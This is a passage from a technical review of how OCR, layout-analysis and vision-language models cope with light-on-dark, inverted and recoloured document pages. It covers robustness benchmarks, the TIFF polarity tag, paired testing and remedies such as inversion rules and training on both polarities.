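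| VGG-16 (CNN) | 90.5% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 90.0% | 59.8% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet (CNN) | 87.1% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| AlexNet (CNN) | 88.5% | 56.7% | 55.9% |
| LayoutLMv2 (transformer that also receives the words) | 88.7% | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| DiT (transformer that uses only the image) | 93.3% | 78.6% | 70.6% |

The four CNNs lost between 24 and 32 percentage points on the new pages, and DiT lost 15. The results can't show how much of this came from colour. Larson and colleagues converted every new page to greyscale, which removes hue but keeps differences in brightness, so a dark blue banner with white lettering became dark grey with white lettering. They did not control for background brightness, and the new pages also differed from the old ones in age, subject and layout.

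They tested one other explanation, that the models had come to depend on the specks and streaks of old scanners. If so, adding such noise to the new pages should have raised their accuracy. The noise changed the accuracy of most models by less than two points and lowered DiT's by eight.

Differences between categories suggest that layout mattered. VGG-16 labelled 97% of the new scientific publications correctly but only 23% of the specifications. Scientific articles tend to look alike whatever their source, while a product specification can take almost any form. The image classifiers worked at 224 × 224 pixels, and at that size a line of 10-point type on a letter-size page is less than three pixels high. They must have judged pages mainly by their overall appearance, so their errors did not come from misreading the text.

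LayoutLMv2 is a partial exception, because it received words that Tesseract had extracted. Tesseract's trouble with light text could have contributed to LayoutLMv2's 33-point loss, the largest in the table, but the study didn't measure this.

A second set, RVL-CDIP-O, has 3,415 pages that belong to none of the 16 categories. A good classifier should be less confident about these than about pages it can label. Larson and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a random page from the 16 categories gets a higher confidence score than a random page from outside them. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.84 to 0.92 when the pages from the 16 categories were old scans, but only 0.55 to 0.75 when they were new. Low confidence was therefore a poor way to tell an unfamiliar-looking invoice from a page outside the 16 categories.

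*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) also found trouble with unfamiliar documents, this time in search. It compared an OCR-based system, which converts pages to text before searching them, with an image-based one, which matches the question directly against images of the pages. The researchers sorted 4,196 documents by scan quality, from digital originals to almost illegible pages. The image-based system did well on the kinds of document it had trained on, but the OCR-based one coped better with others. The OCR-based system also used a much larger model, with 90 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, so the difference may not come from OCR itself. The study did not compare colours or polarities.

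### Photographs behind a page

Layout analysis means drawing a box around each part of a page and labelling it, for example as text, a title or a table. In *RoDLA*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well models do this on damaged pages. They applied 12 perturbations, each at three levels of severity, to three document collections, producing about 450,000 images. All the models had trained only on clean pages.

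One of the 12 perturbations changes the background by inserting one, three or five photographs from ImageNet at random places in the page. Another adds glare or shadow to part of the page, and a third covers it with hundreds of thin curved lines that imitate paper fibres. None of them inverts the page or gives it a uniform colour.

The table shows eight of the twelve models tested on pages from PubLayNet, a collection of medical articles. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a model finds more of the regions, labels them correctly and draws fewer false boxes.

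| Model | Clean pages | Photographs in the background | Glare or shadow | Paper fibres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutParser | 89.0 | 45.9 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.2 | 53.2 | 81.4 | 24.3 |
| DocSegTr | 90.4 | 46.2 | 69.3 | 0.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 91.0 | 48.7 | 79.0 | 31.9 |
| SwinDocSegmenter | 93.7 | 46.6 | 87.9 | 0.5 |
| DiT | 94.5 | 79.6 | 87.2 | 41.8 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 95.1 | 68.5 | 86.5 | 45.1 |
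| RoDLA | 96.0 | 61.6 | 91.6 | 0.3 |

Across all twelve models, photographs behind the text lowered the score by 15 to 47 points, and glare or shadow lowered it by 4 to 21. The fibres lowered it the most, and several models found almost nothing on those pages. Patterns behind the text did far more harm than changes in brightness, much as textures behind photographed objects did more harm than plain white backgrounds.

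The photographs may exaggerate the effect, however. "Figure" is one of the five labels in PubLayNet, and an inserted photograph looks like a figure. Labelling it as one is a reasonable prediction, but it would lower the model's score unless the researchers had added the photograph to the correct answers. A plain coloured background would not cause this problem.

RoDLA, the researchers' own model, was built to resist perturbations and did best on clean pages, but DiT scored 18 points higher on pages with photographs. Unlike the other models, DiT and LayoutLMv3 had been pretrained on a large collection of scanned documents. This fits the view that narrow training data causes such failures, although the models also differ in design.

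### Why a perturbation score doesn't measure colour

Chen and colleagues also scored each perturbation for its overall effect. A clean page scores 0, the inserted photographs 26.70, the fibres 40.57, and glare or shadow 10.67. Part of each score is the error of one particular model, so the scores don't measure only how much each change alters the page.

The score combines three quantities, averaged over severity levels. Two come from MS-SSIM and CW-SSIM, which measure how similar an altered image is to its original. The third is Faster R-CNN's error, which is 100 minus its mAP.

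| Perturbation | Published score | Error of Faster R-CNN on PubLayNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in the background | 26.70 | 46.8 |
| Paper fibres | 40.57 | 75.7 |
| Glare or shadow | 10.67 | 18.6 |

If the score is a plain average of the three quantities, Faster R-CNN's error accounts for about 60% of each of these scores. (A plain average seems more likely than the printed formula, which divides by two instead of three, because half of Faster R-CNN's error on pages with watermarks would be 10.6, more than the published watermark score of 9.05.) A high score can therefore mean that a perturbation changes the page a lot, or that Faster R-CNN handles it badly. The same pages would get different scores with a different reference model.

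Inversion shows why the other two quantities need care as well. MS-SSIM compares the pattern of light and dark in the two images with a term much like a correlation. A negative has exactly the opposite pattern, so this term would be close to −1, the worst possible value. CW-SSIM first converts both images into wavelet coefficients, which record how brightness changes from place to place. Inversion reverses the sign of every coefficient. If x stands for the coefficients of the page and y for those of the altered page, then, leaving out the weights in the full formula,

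```
CW-SSIM = (2|Σ x·y*| + K) / (Σ|x|² + Σ|y|² + K)

with y = −x:   (2Σ|x|² + K) / (2Σ|x|² + K) = 1
```

Here y* is the complex conjugate of y, and K is a small constant. The vertical bars remove the minus sign, so a negative gets the highest possible score. This measure would therefore rate an inverted page as undamaged, while the other would rate it as severely damaged. Neither measures whether a model could still use the page.

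### Changes of contrast and displaced colours

More recent benchmarks test vision-language models. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) introduced OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions about documents, receipts, screenshots, charts and other images that contain text. To choose its perturbations, they ran a pilot with 18 candidates, six models and 100 questions. They applied each candidate at four levels, set so that different perturbations changed the image by a similar amount on a measure of perceptual difference.

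For each perturbation, they calculated the mean relative drop, which is the fraction of their original accuracy that models lost on average. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 0.25.

| Perturbation | Mean relative drop |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | .461 |
| Glass blur (moves pixels about locally, as frosted glass does) | .445 |
| Colour shift | .230 |
| Slight rotation | .142 |
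| Brightness | .058 |
| Contrast | .044 |

Glass blur reduced the models' accuracy about ten times as much as changes in contrast did. The contrast effect may be partly noise, because accuracy rose in 8 of the 18 steps from one severity level to the next. The pilot was small, but it suggests that moderate changes in brightness and contrast do little harm as long as the text stays sharp.

This does not extend to inversion. A simple way to change contrast is to move every pixel value x towards or away from middle grey:

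```
x′ = 0.5 + c·(x − 0.5)

c = 1:    the original image
c = 0.5:  half the contrast
c = 0:    uniform grey
c = −1:   x′ = 1 − x, the negative
```

An ordinary contrast test uses only positive values of c, so it changes the difference between text and paper but keeps dark text darker than the paper. Inversion needs a negative c, and none of the 18 perturbations is an inversion.

The "colour shift" is also easy to misread. In the final benchmark, it displaces the colour channels relative to one another by three, four or five pixels. Suppose that a black stroke three pixels wide crosses white paper, and the red channel moves three pixels to the right:

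| Channel | Where the stroke was | The next three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green and blue | 0 | 1 |
| Visible colour | Red | Cyan |

The black letter turns into a red one with a cyan copy beside it. Small letters then overlap with copies of their neighbours. The relative drop of .230 therefore reflects both the change of colour and the doubled outlines, and it doesn't show how the models would handle cleanly printed red or cyan text.

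Cheng and colleagues kept colour shift, glass blur, motion blur, snow and an elastic distortion for the full benchmark, but dropped brightness and contrast. They then tested 18 models. In the condition where it did worst, the average model kept 83% of its accuracy on documents and similar images, but only 68% on charts, diagrams and tables. In a table or chart, a small error in position can link a number to the wrong label.

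### Inverted images in a general benchmark

The most direct recent test of inversion is *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which applies 49 kinds of alteration, including full colour inversion, to images from two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench tests a broad range of visual skills, and MMMU-Pro has harder questions from university subjects. The main results are averages over nine openly available models.

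Inversion lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points on MMBench but by only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues concluded that perception, unlike reasoning, depends on absolute colour relationships. But the gap is smaller than it looks, because the models needed the images much less on MMMU-Pro. The researchers also asked every question without its image, so one can calculate how much of the image's benefit inversion removed.

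| Questions | Ordinary image | No image | Loss from inversion | Share of the image's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 88.2% | 41.5% | 10.1 points | 22% |
| MMMU-Pro | 36.0% | 24.0% | 1.4 points | 12% |

By this measure, inversion did about twice as much harm on MMBench as on MMMU-Pro, whereas the drop in percentage points was seven times as large. The loss on MMMU-Pro was also only about seven of the 532 questions, so the 12% is uncertain. The figures don't support a sharp division between perception that depends on colour and reasoning that doesn't.

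Inversion was still one of the more harmful changes to MMBench images. Severely reducing brightness lowered scores by only 1.6 points, while solarising, which inverts only the brighter pixels, lowered them by 5.6 points even at its mildest setting. On a page of text, solarising can be worse than full inversion because it can turn white paper black while leaving black ink unchanged, which makes the words invisible.

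Part of the loss on MMBench may come from the answer key rather than model errors, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers after altering the images. If a question asks for the colour of a car, inversion changes the correct answer, and a model that describes the inverted car accurately is marked wrong. The benchmark also covers many kinds of image, and the average doesn't separate pages of text from photographs. The 10.1-point loss therefore shows that colour inversion affects vision-language models, but it doesn't estimate the loss on documents.

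The models kept almost 90% of their original accuracy on inverted MMBench images, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks of 2017 kept little more than half. This comparison can't show how much of the weakness has gone, because choosing among a few written answers is a different task from naming a class without any context. Still, it makes a near-total loss of accuracy on inverted pages unlikely for models of this kind.

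### Coloured pages and faint text

*PP-OCRv5* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports error scores by background colour for OmniDocBench, a test of how well software converts PDF pages into text. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B scored 0.234 for text on white, 0.155 on a single colour and 0.148 on several colours, where 0 is perfect.

The model read text on coloured backgrounds better, more likely because the texts were different than because the colour helped. White pages may include more dense or difficult passages, and coloured pages may have more short headings in large type. The benchmark did not recolour the same text, so its figures can't isolate the effect of the background. However, they give no sign that this model failed on coloured pages in general.

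Cui and colleagues also tested how the variety of training images affects a small OCR system. They sorted images of text lines into 1,000 groups by appearance and built five training sets of 600,000 lines each, drawn from 200 to 1,000 of the groups. Variety was very important for accuracy. This supports the narrow-data view for printed text, but the groups differed in many aspects of appearance, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of colour.

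*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) examined text colour more directly and reports that vision-language models can give different answers to the same words when only their formatting changes. When the text became fainter against its background, several models relied more on whatever stood out visually, including misleading text added as a decoy. In a simpler test with single words, accuracy rose from low to high over a fairly narrow range of contrast that depended on the model and letter size.

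A threshold like this could also explain why contrast had so little effect in the OCR-Robust pilot. A moderate reduction in contrast leaves text readable if it starts well above the threshold, but can make text near the threshold unreadable. Grey text on a white page, or dark blue on black, may therefore cause errors even in a model that has no difficulty with inversion.

The single-word test measured contrast by ΔE, a distance between two colours. In its basic form, ΔE is symmetric, so black on white and white on black have the same value. A graph of accuracy against ΔE can show how faint text may become before a model fails, but not whether light text is harder to read than dark text.

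### Screens and dark themes

A dark theme is the most common form of light text on a dark background. Unlike an exact negative, it usually replaces white with dark grey, leaves photographs unchanged and keeps the colours of some buttons. A model could read the text correctly and still miss an icon that has lost its usual contrast.

Such errors matter most for screen agents, which are programs that use a vision-language model or similar software to operate a computer, for instance by clicking and typing. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 207 web and mobile tasks, with and without 42 kinds of disturbance. With disturbances, the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original value.

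These large losses combine the effects of many kinds of disturbance. The seven on mobile phones were overlays, larger fonts, a rotated screen, promotions, incoming calls, notifications and the on-screen keyboard. None is a dark theme, and the overall figures don't measure the effect of a colour change. An agent may also fail because a pop-up covers a button, which has nothing to do with how well it sees.

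*SCREENHAYSTACK* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of position but, again, not of colour. The researchers placed the same icons at 1,600 positions on screenshots and asked five models to click on them. All five had "blind zones", parts of the screen where they often missed. To check that position was the cause, the researchers moved targets in another set of screenshots. Moving targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving others out raised it by 8.1.

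The researchers then showed that gaps in training data can create such zones. They trained models on artificial examples with certain positions missing and tested them on the whole screen. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.4% when the examples lacked a range of horizontal positions and 95.3% when they lacked a range of vertical positions. Its accuracy fell to 77.4% when a region was missing in both directions. Adding examples in the weak region brought it back to 94.1%.

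Training data could have similar gaps in colour. A training set might contain plenty of white text and plenty of red backgrounds but very little white text on red. It is still unknown whether a model would then fail on that combination, because position and colour may not behave alike. The experiment does show that a modern vision-language model can have a specific weakness that is not visible in its average score, and that the right training examples can largely remove it.

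### How fluent text can hide a misread image

Polarity tests are harder to interpret for vision-language models than for digit classifiers, because a vision-language model can misread a letter and still produce the right word. It generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on both the image and what usually follows the preceding text.

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reader would combine the two kinds of evidence:

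```
odds after reading = odds from the image × odds from the wording

"total" or "tofal":  1/5 × 1000/1 = 200 to 1 for "total"
"17" or "11":        1/5 ×    1/1 = 5 to 1 for "11"
```

Suppose a page shows "total" and "17" in light text, and the image evidence favours the wrong reading of each by five to one. For "total", the wording favours the real word by a thousand to one, which outweighs the image evidence. For "17", the wording favours neither number, so the error remains. These odds are invented, and a vision-language model does not calculate them explicitly, but the same trade-off applies.

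Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how far models go in this direction. They took 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text, altered about 5% of the characters and printed the result clearly. One method scrambled the middle letters of words, turning "standard" into "sdanartd", which a faithful system should copy as printed. The table shows how often systems replaced scrambled English words with the originals, and how much their overall word error rate rose.

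| System | Scrambled words changed back | Rise in word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0% | 0.17 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0.13 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.65% | 0.97 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.35% | 2.29 points |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 58.63% | 3.42 points |

One vision-language model changed more than half of the scrambled words back to their original form, while Gemini-3-Flash changed none, so combining images with a language model does not always lead to rewriting. The overall error rate hides much of this difference because scrambling affected only about 7% of the words. Qwen3-VL-4B also got unaltered words wrong 7.3 times as often on scrambled pages as on the originals.

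Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar pattern in Ancient Greek and Arabic. On scans of Greek books, the vision-language model LightOnOCR-1B and Kraken, a traditional OCR program trained on such books, both had a median character error rate of 4.1%. But when the researchers altered the characters in clearly printed Greek text, making it harder to predict, the median rise in error rate was 12.6 percentage points for LightOnOCR-1B and only 2.8 for Kraken.

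However, not every fluent error is a guess. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each piece of output with and without the image. The image contributed less when olmOCR-2-7B wrote a wrong but real Greek word than when it confused similar-looking letters, but for Qwen3-VL-8B the image contributed more to the wrong words. The researchers also note that unusual sequences of characters may simply be harder for the models to process.

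Omitted text can be as hard to notice as rewritten text, because someone who sees only a model's answer may have little reason to suspect that anything is missing. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 300 images in which text drawn in sharp outlines lay on top of other text in soft shading. People could read both. At 512 × 512 pixels, most of the models read the outlined text almost as well as people did but hardly ever extracted all of the shaded text. When the images were shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the outlined text became unreadable, and the models read the shaded text with high accuracy. Shrinking an image adds no information, so the shaded text must have been available in the larger image too.

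None of these transcription studies inverted a page or changed its colours, but they affect how much a good score on inverted text would prove. A model might transcribe a negative of a letter almost perfectly because the sentences are predictable, yet misread the account number at the top. Predictable wording could also make an old OCR program look more sensitive to polarity than a vision-language model, even if both got equally poor information from the image.

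### Comparisons that are still missing

The document studies described here do not report accuracy on the same pages in both dark-on-light and light-on-dark versions, so the size of the polarity effect on a vision-language model reading an invoice is unknown and could be close to zero. The 10.1-point loss on MMBench comes from nine open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and it may not hold for larger commercial models.

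There is a similar gap in layout analysis, because Chen and colleagues tested photographs, shadows and fibres, none of which appear on a plain dark page. Such a page could be easy for a model that finds text by its outlines, or hard for one that has learned to treat large dark areas as figures.

Pages that mix dark-on-light and light-on-dark text, like the forms Tesseract had trouble with, may be the hardest case. Many screens also mix the two, combining a dark menu with a light document. A model could read either kind of text well on a uniform page and still skip the smaller area on a mixed one, as the commercial models skipped one of two legible texts.

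## How to test and prepare a model for documents with unfamiliar colours

Anyone with a set of pages and the correct answers can measure how much accuracy their model loses on light text. It helps to find out first where the light-text pages come from, because they may come from misread image files, which have an exact and simple fix.

### Where light text on a dark background comes from

Some documents have dark areas by design. Apps and websites offer dark themes, many slides have dark backgrounds, and tables often have white headings on a dark band. Javed and Nagabhushan (2020), in *Automatic Page Segmentation Without Decompressing the Run-Length Compressed Text Documents*, note that printed documents sometimes use white on black to highlight important information. Such pages usually contain both dark-on-light and light-on-dark text.

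Scans of old newspapers can come out inverted because libraries copied the papers onto microfilm, which is often negative. According to NEDCC's *6.1 microfilm and microfiche*, a leaflet from a US conservation centre, the master copy is usually a negative, while duplicates can be positive or negative. State of Connecticut's *Selecting Microfilm for Newspaper Digitization* recommends scanning a negative duplicate, because the positive copies that library visitors used are usually scratched and have more noise, which weakens OCR. The Library of Congress also tells its partners to scan from a negative in *The National Digital Newspaper Program (NDNP) Technical Guidelines for Applicants* (2025).

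Somebody therefore has to turn the image back into a positive. In an example from FADGI, a US federal initiative that publishes digitisation guidelines, the clearest parts of a negative become 97% black and the densest parts 3% black. The ink is clear on a negative, so the text ends up dark. If an operator forgets this step, or applies it to a positive film, every page comes out white on black. One setting may not suit all the images from a reel. For example, the Library of Congress says that operators should not invert the polarity of the test targets they scan to check the equipment.

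### When an image file reverses black and white

TIFF, a file format common in scanning, lets the same number stand for black in one file and white in another. Carlsen (1992), in *TIFF Revision 6.0*, sets out how a program should find out which applies:

1. The first eight bytes of the file give the location of a directory of fields.
2. Each directory entry takes up 12 bytes. It contains an identifying number called a tag, a data type, a count of values, and either the value itself or its location.
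3. Tag 262, PhotometricInterpretation, is 0 if zero means white (WhiteIsZero) and 1 if zero means black (BlackIsZero).
4. The program uses this value to convert the stored numbers into brightness.

The specification includes a sample file, in which the entry looks like this in hexadecimal notation:

```
0106       0003             00000001     0001 0000
tag 262    16-bit number    one value    1 = BlackIsZero
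```

For a greyscale image with 8 bits per pixel, the conversion from a stored value v to a brightness x between 0 and 1 is

```
BlackIsZero:   x = v / 255
WhiteIsZero:   x = 1 − v / 255
```

If a program ignores the tag and always divides by 255, it turns every WhiteIsZero file into an exact negative. An image viewer may still follow the tag, so a person sees black text on white while the model receives white text on black. Carlsen gives the tag no default value and warns programmers not to rely on one.

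Fax-compressed data already describes each row as runs of white and black pixels, which can conflict with the tag. The same *TIFF 6.0 Specification* (1992) resolves the conflict with a convention it calls somewhat arbitrary. WhiteIsZero is normal and leaves the runs as they are, while BlackIsZero means the program must swap black and white. A program that decodes the runs but ignores the tag will therefore read normal fax files correctly but get black and white the wrong way round in BlackIsZero files.

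A developer can check for this error by averaging the pixel values that reach the model from a page that is mostly white paper. On a scale where 1 is white, the average should be close to 1. If it is close to 0, correcting the file reader solves the problem without changing the model.

### The same pages in different colours

A paired test isolates the effect of polarity by showing the model the same pages in several colour versions, with the same resolution, file format and questions. A separate collection of dark pages can't do this, because those pages may also have different fonts, layouts or subjects.

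The most important comparison is between the original page and its full negative. Recolouring only the text or only the background then helps to identify the cause of any loss in performance. Inverting only the text would turn black text white, making it invisible on white paper, but using grey instead allows a fair comparison. In the table, 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Version | Text | Background | Step from background to text |
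|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Full negative | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Dark text on grey | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Light text on grey | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Grey text on a light page | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Grey text on a dark page | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |

The last four versions have the same difference in pixel values between text and background. If the model does worse whenever the text is lighter than the background, polarity is the likely cause. If it does worse only on the dark page, the large dark area is a more likely cause. If it does equally badly on all four, the problem is probably low contrast.

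For a web page or a digital document, the tester can change the colours in the source file. A scan has blurred letter edges, which need intermediate shades. If t and p are the original text and paper values, and t′ and p′ are the new ones, each pixel x becomes

```
a  = (p − x) / (p − t)            share of ink in the pixel
x′ = a·t′ + (1 − a)·p′            recoloured pixel
```

If the text is 0.1 and the paper is 0.9, an edge pixel of 0.5 is half ink. With light text of 0.9 on a grey page of 0.5, that pixel becomes 0.7. The formula works only where the text and the paper each have a uniform colour, so photographs and coloured headings need separate treatment.

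People should then transcribe a sample of every version. Each person should see a given page in only one version, or they may remember the words. The sample should include account numbers and names, which a language model can't easily guess from the surrounding text.

*Guidelines for External Disturbance Factors in the Use of OCR* (2025) notes that people often miss uneven lighting that seriously affects OCR. It grades pages by whether the pixel values of characters and background overlap. On some pages, the values overlap across the whole page but remain separate around each character. On worse pages, they overlap around at least one character. The same check is useful for recoloured scans, because a shadow that was harmless on white paper may matter more on grey.

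Testers should report results separately for each version, as OCR researchers already do for other conditions. *MIDV-2019* (2019), a dataset of identity documents filmed with mobile phones, gives Tesseract's accuracy under seven recording conditions. Accuracy was highest for documents lying on a table and by far the lowest in poor light, which a single average would not have shown.

### How an average hides the loss

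Consider an invented collection of 1,000 pages, of which 3% are dark. A model reads 98% of the light pages correctly but only 60% of the dark ones:

```
970 light pages × 0.98 = 950.6
 30 dark pages  × 0.60 =  18.0
total                    968.6 of 1,000 = 96.9%
```

The overall accuracy of 96.9% doesn't show that the model is 38 percentage points less accurate on dark pages than on the rest. Even if it misread every dark page, its overall accuracy would still be 95.1%.

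Reporting the dark pages separately reveals the gap, but 30 pages are too few to measure it well. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

```
±1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) = ±0.175
```

or about ±18 points, so the true accuracy on dark pages could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 370 dark pages. At 3% of the collection, a tester would have to go through more than 12,000 pages to find that many. Making dark versions of light pages is much quicker.

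Pairing also makes small losses easier to detect. In another invented example, a model reads 200 pages in both versions:

| | Dark version right | Dark version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Light version right | 165 | 15 |
| Light version wrong | 3 | 17 |

The model gets 90% of the light versions and 84% of the dark ones right, a loss of 6 points. If these results came from two unrelated sets of 200 pages, the margin of error would be about ±6.6 points, and the loss could be due to chance. With pairs, only the 18 pages that the model gets right in just one version contribute to the estimated loss. The margin shrinks to about ±4.1 points, so the loss is clearly greater than zero.

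### Inverting pages or regions by rule

The simplest remedy is to detect dark pages and invert them before the model reads them. Javed and Nagabhushan tested a similar rule on black-and-white scans. Their program counts the black and white pixels in each row. If there are more black pixels, it treats the row as part of an inverted region and swaps the two colours. The count can be misleading for a few rows near the bottom of a line of text, so the program treats those rows the same way as their neighbours.

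The program found all 463 inverted lines in 62 documents that contained only text, and all 101 in ten documents that also had figures, tables or graphs. These are the only measured results for a document remedy among the sources discussed here, but they are limited evidence. The researchers had added the inverted regions themselves in 56 of the 62 text documents. The program also wrongly inverted figures that had large dark areas, but the score counts only missed lines, so these errors didn't lower it. The researchers didn't run OCR before and after the correction, so the gain in reading accuracy is unknown.

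The rule can also miss small regions. If a dark table heading covers 40% of the page's width and white letters fill a fifth of that area, only 32% of the pixels in those rows are black, so the rule doesn't detect the heading. Javed and Nagabhushan repeat the count within each text column, which finds dark bands that cross a single column. But they assume that an inverted region is never smaller than a line of text, so their method could still miss a single highlighted word.

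More elaborate rules use the distribution of brightness. One method divides the pixels into a darker and a lighter group and calculates the between-class variance,

```
w₁ · w₂ · (μ₁ − μ₂)²
```

where w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the pixels and μ₁ and μ₂ their average brightness. It then brightens the image by raising every pixel to a power below one, such as a square root, and calculates the variance again. Earlier researchers had observed that the variance rises for light text and falls for dark text. Yadav and Perepu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Power-law Transformation on Images for Text Polarity Detection*, showed that this depends on certain conditions. One is that text and background cover roughly equal areas, which is rarely true of a full page.

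A two-tone image reveals a more basic problem. Its shares w₁ and w₂ stay the same after brightening, so only the difference between the two tones matters:

| Darker tone | Lighter tone | Difference before | Difference after taking square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The variance rises for the first pair of tones and falls for the second, whichever tone is the text. The method would therefore classify black text on a dark grey page as light text. It detects whether an image is dark overall, which often but not always means that the text is light. Yadav and Perepu also left images with both polarities to future work.

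Commercial software can have similar limits. Accusoft's manual describes a function that inverts either a whole image or a chosen rectangle, but the automatic setting always acts on the whole image, so it can't correct a page that has both dark-on-light and light-on-dark text. The manual doesn't report how often the automatic decision is right.

Someone replying to Chris suggested using pixAutoPhotoinvert, a function in the image-processing library Leptonica, on forms with some inverted text. Chris considered writing something similar, but the discussion ends without a test.

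### Reading both versions

Instead of detecting polarity, a program can read each page twice, once as it is and once inverted, and keep the result with the higher confidence. This takes twice as long, as Chris noted. *How to extract text for processing by tesseract v4?* did this separately for each region of a page, with mixed results.

A similar method exists for rotated text. *Image Captioning as an Assistive Technology* (2020) describes a system that reads each photograph in four orientations and uses a dictionary and the OCR program's confidence to choose among the results. A dictionary could also help choose between polarities, but not for serial numbers or amounts of money.

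This remedy depends on choosing correctly between the two readings. Suppose all the pages in the invented example with 200 pairs arrive dark. Inverting every page gives 180 correct readings. A program that always chose the better reading would get 183, but one that chose correctly on only 12 of the 18 disputed pages would get 177. Reading both versions therefore makes most sense when nobody knows which pages are dark. If they are all dark, inverting them is faster and may be more accurate.

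### Training on both polarities

Training on both polarities removes the need to correct each page. It worked well for the small networks that Hosseini and colleagues tested, but nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement on whole documents.

Fully inverted training pages don't cover dark grey themes, blue headings or pages that mix dark-on-light and light-on-dark text, so developers should also recolour individual regions. They should include enough dark examples of every document type, because with only a few, the model could learn a false link such as "dark pages are slides". They also need to correct any question or answer that mentions a colour.

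Developers can leave some colour combinations out of training and use them only for testing, to find out whether what the model learned carries over to other colours. They can also use a network designed to ignore polarity, but this requires a new or modified model.

### Updating the normalisation statistics

If a network uses batch normalisation, a developer can recalculate its stored averages from unlabelled dark pages without changing its weights. In the first layer, this removes the brightness shift but leaves the sign of each response reversed. It should therefore help a network that fails because the page is too bright or too dark, but it won't make a detector for dark-to-light edges respond to light-to-dark ones. These expectations come from the first-layer arithmetic, not from measurements on documents.

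The update also needs batches of similar pages, because the average of a batch that is half light and half dark pages suits neither kind. Many transformers instead use layer normalisation, which calculates averages from each input separately, so they have no stored averages to update.

### Mixed pages, photographs and coloured text

A test set should include pages on which a remedy could do damage. The table compares the likely effect of each remedy in three difficult cases.

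| Remedy | Page with dark and light text | Photograph on a dark page | Colours that carry meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert the whole page | Moves the problem to the other text | Turns the photograph into a negative | Changes red to cyan |
| Invert regions | Works if the program finds every region | May invert a dark photograph by mistake | Changes colours in the inverted regions |
| Read both versions | Works if the program chooses region by region | May keep the reading with the negative photograph | May keep the reading with the wrong colours |
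| Train on both polarities | Works best if training includes mixed pages | Leaves the photograph unchanged | May teach the model to ignore colour |
| Update the statistics | One average has to serve both parts | Leaves the photograph unchanged | Leaves the colours unchanged |

Inverting only the lightness of each colour can preserve some of the colour's meaning. In HSL, which describes a colour by hue, saturation and lightness, the dark red (204, 0, 0) becomes the lighter red (255, 51, 51) instead of cyan. But pure red has a lightness of one half and doesn't change, so white text on pure red becomes black text on the same red. In greyscale, the difference between text and background shrinks from 179 to 76.

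For text on a strongly coloured background, using a single colour channel can work better, and the best channel depends on the colours. For white text on pure red, the green channel works well because white has a value of 255 and red has a value of 0, so inverting the channel gives black text on white at full contrast. In the red channel, both colours have a value of 255 and the text disappears. A reply in *How to extract text for processing by tesseract v4?* suggested using a single channel for white on red, but incorrectly guessed that the red channel would be best. Keeping only one channel discards the colour information, so a system that also has to answer questions about the colours should keep the original image alongside the corrected one.
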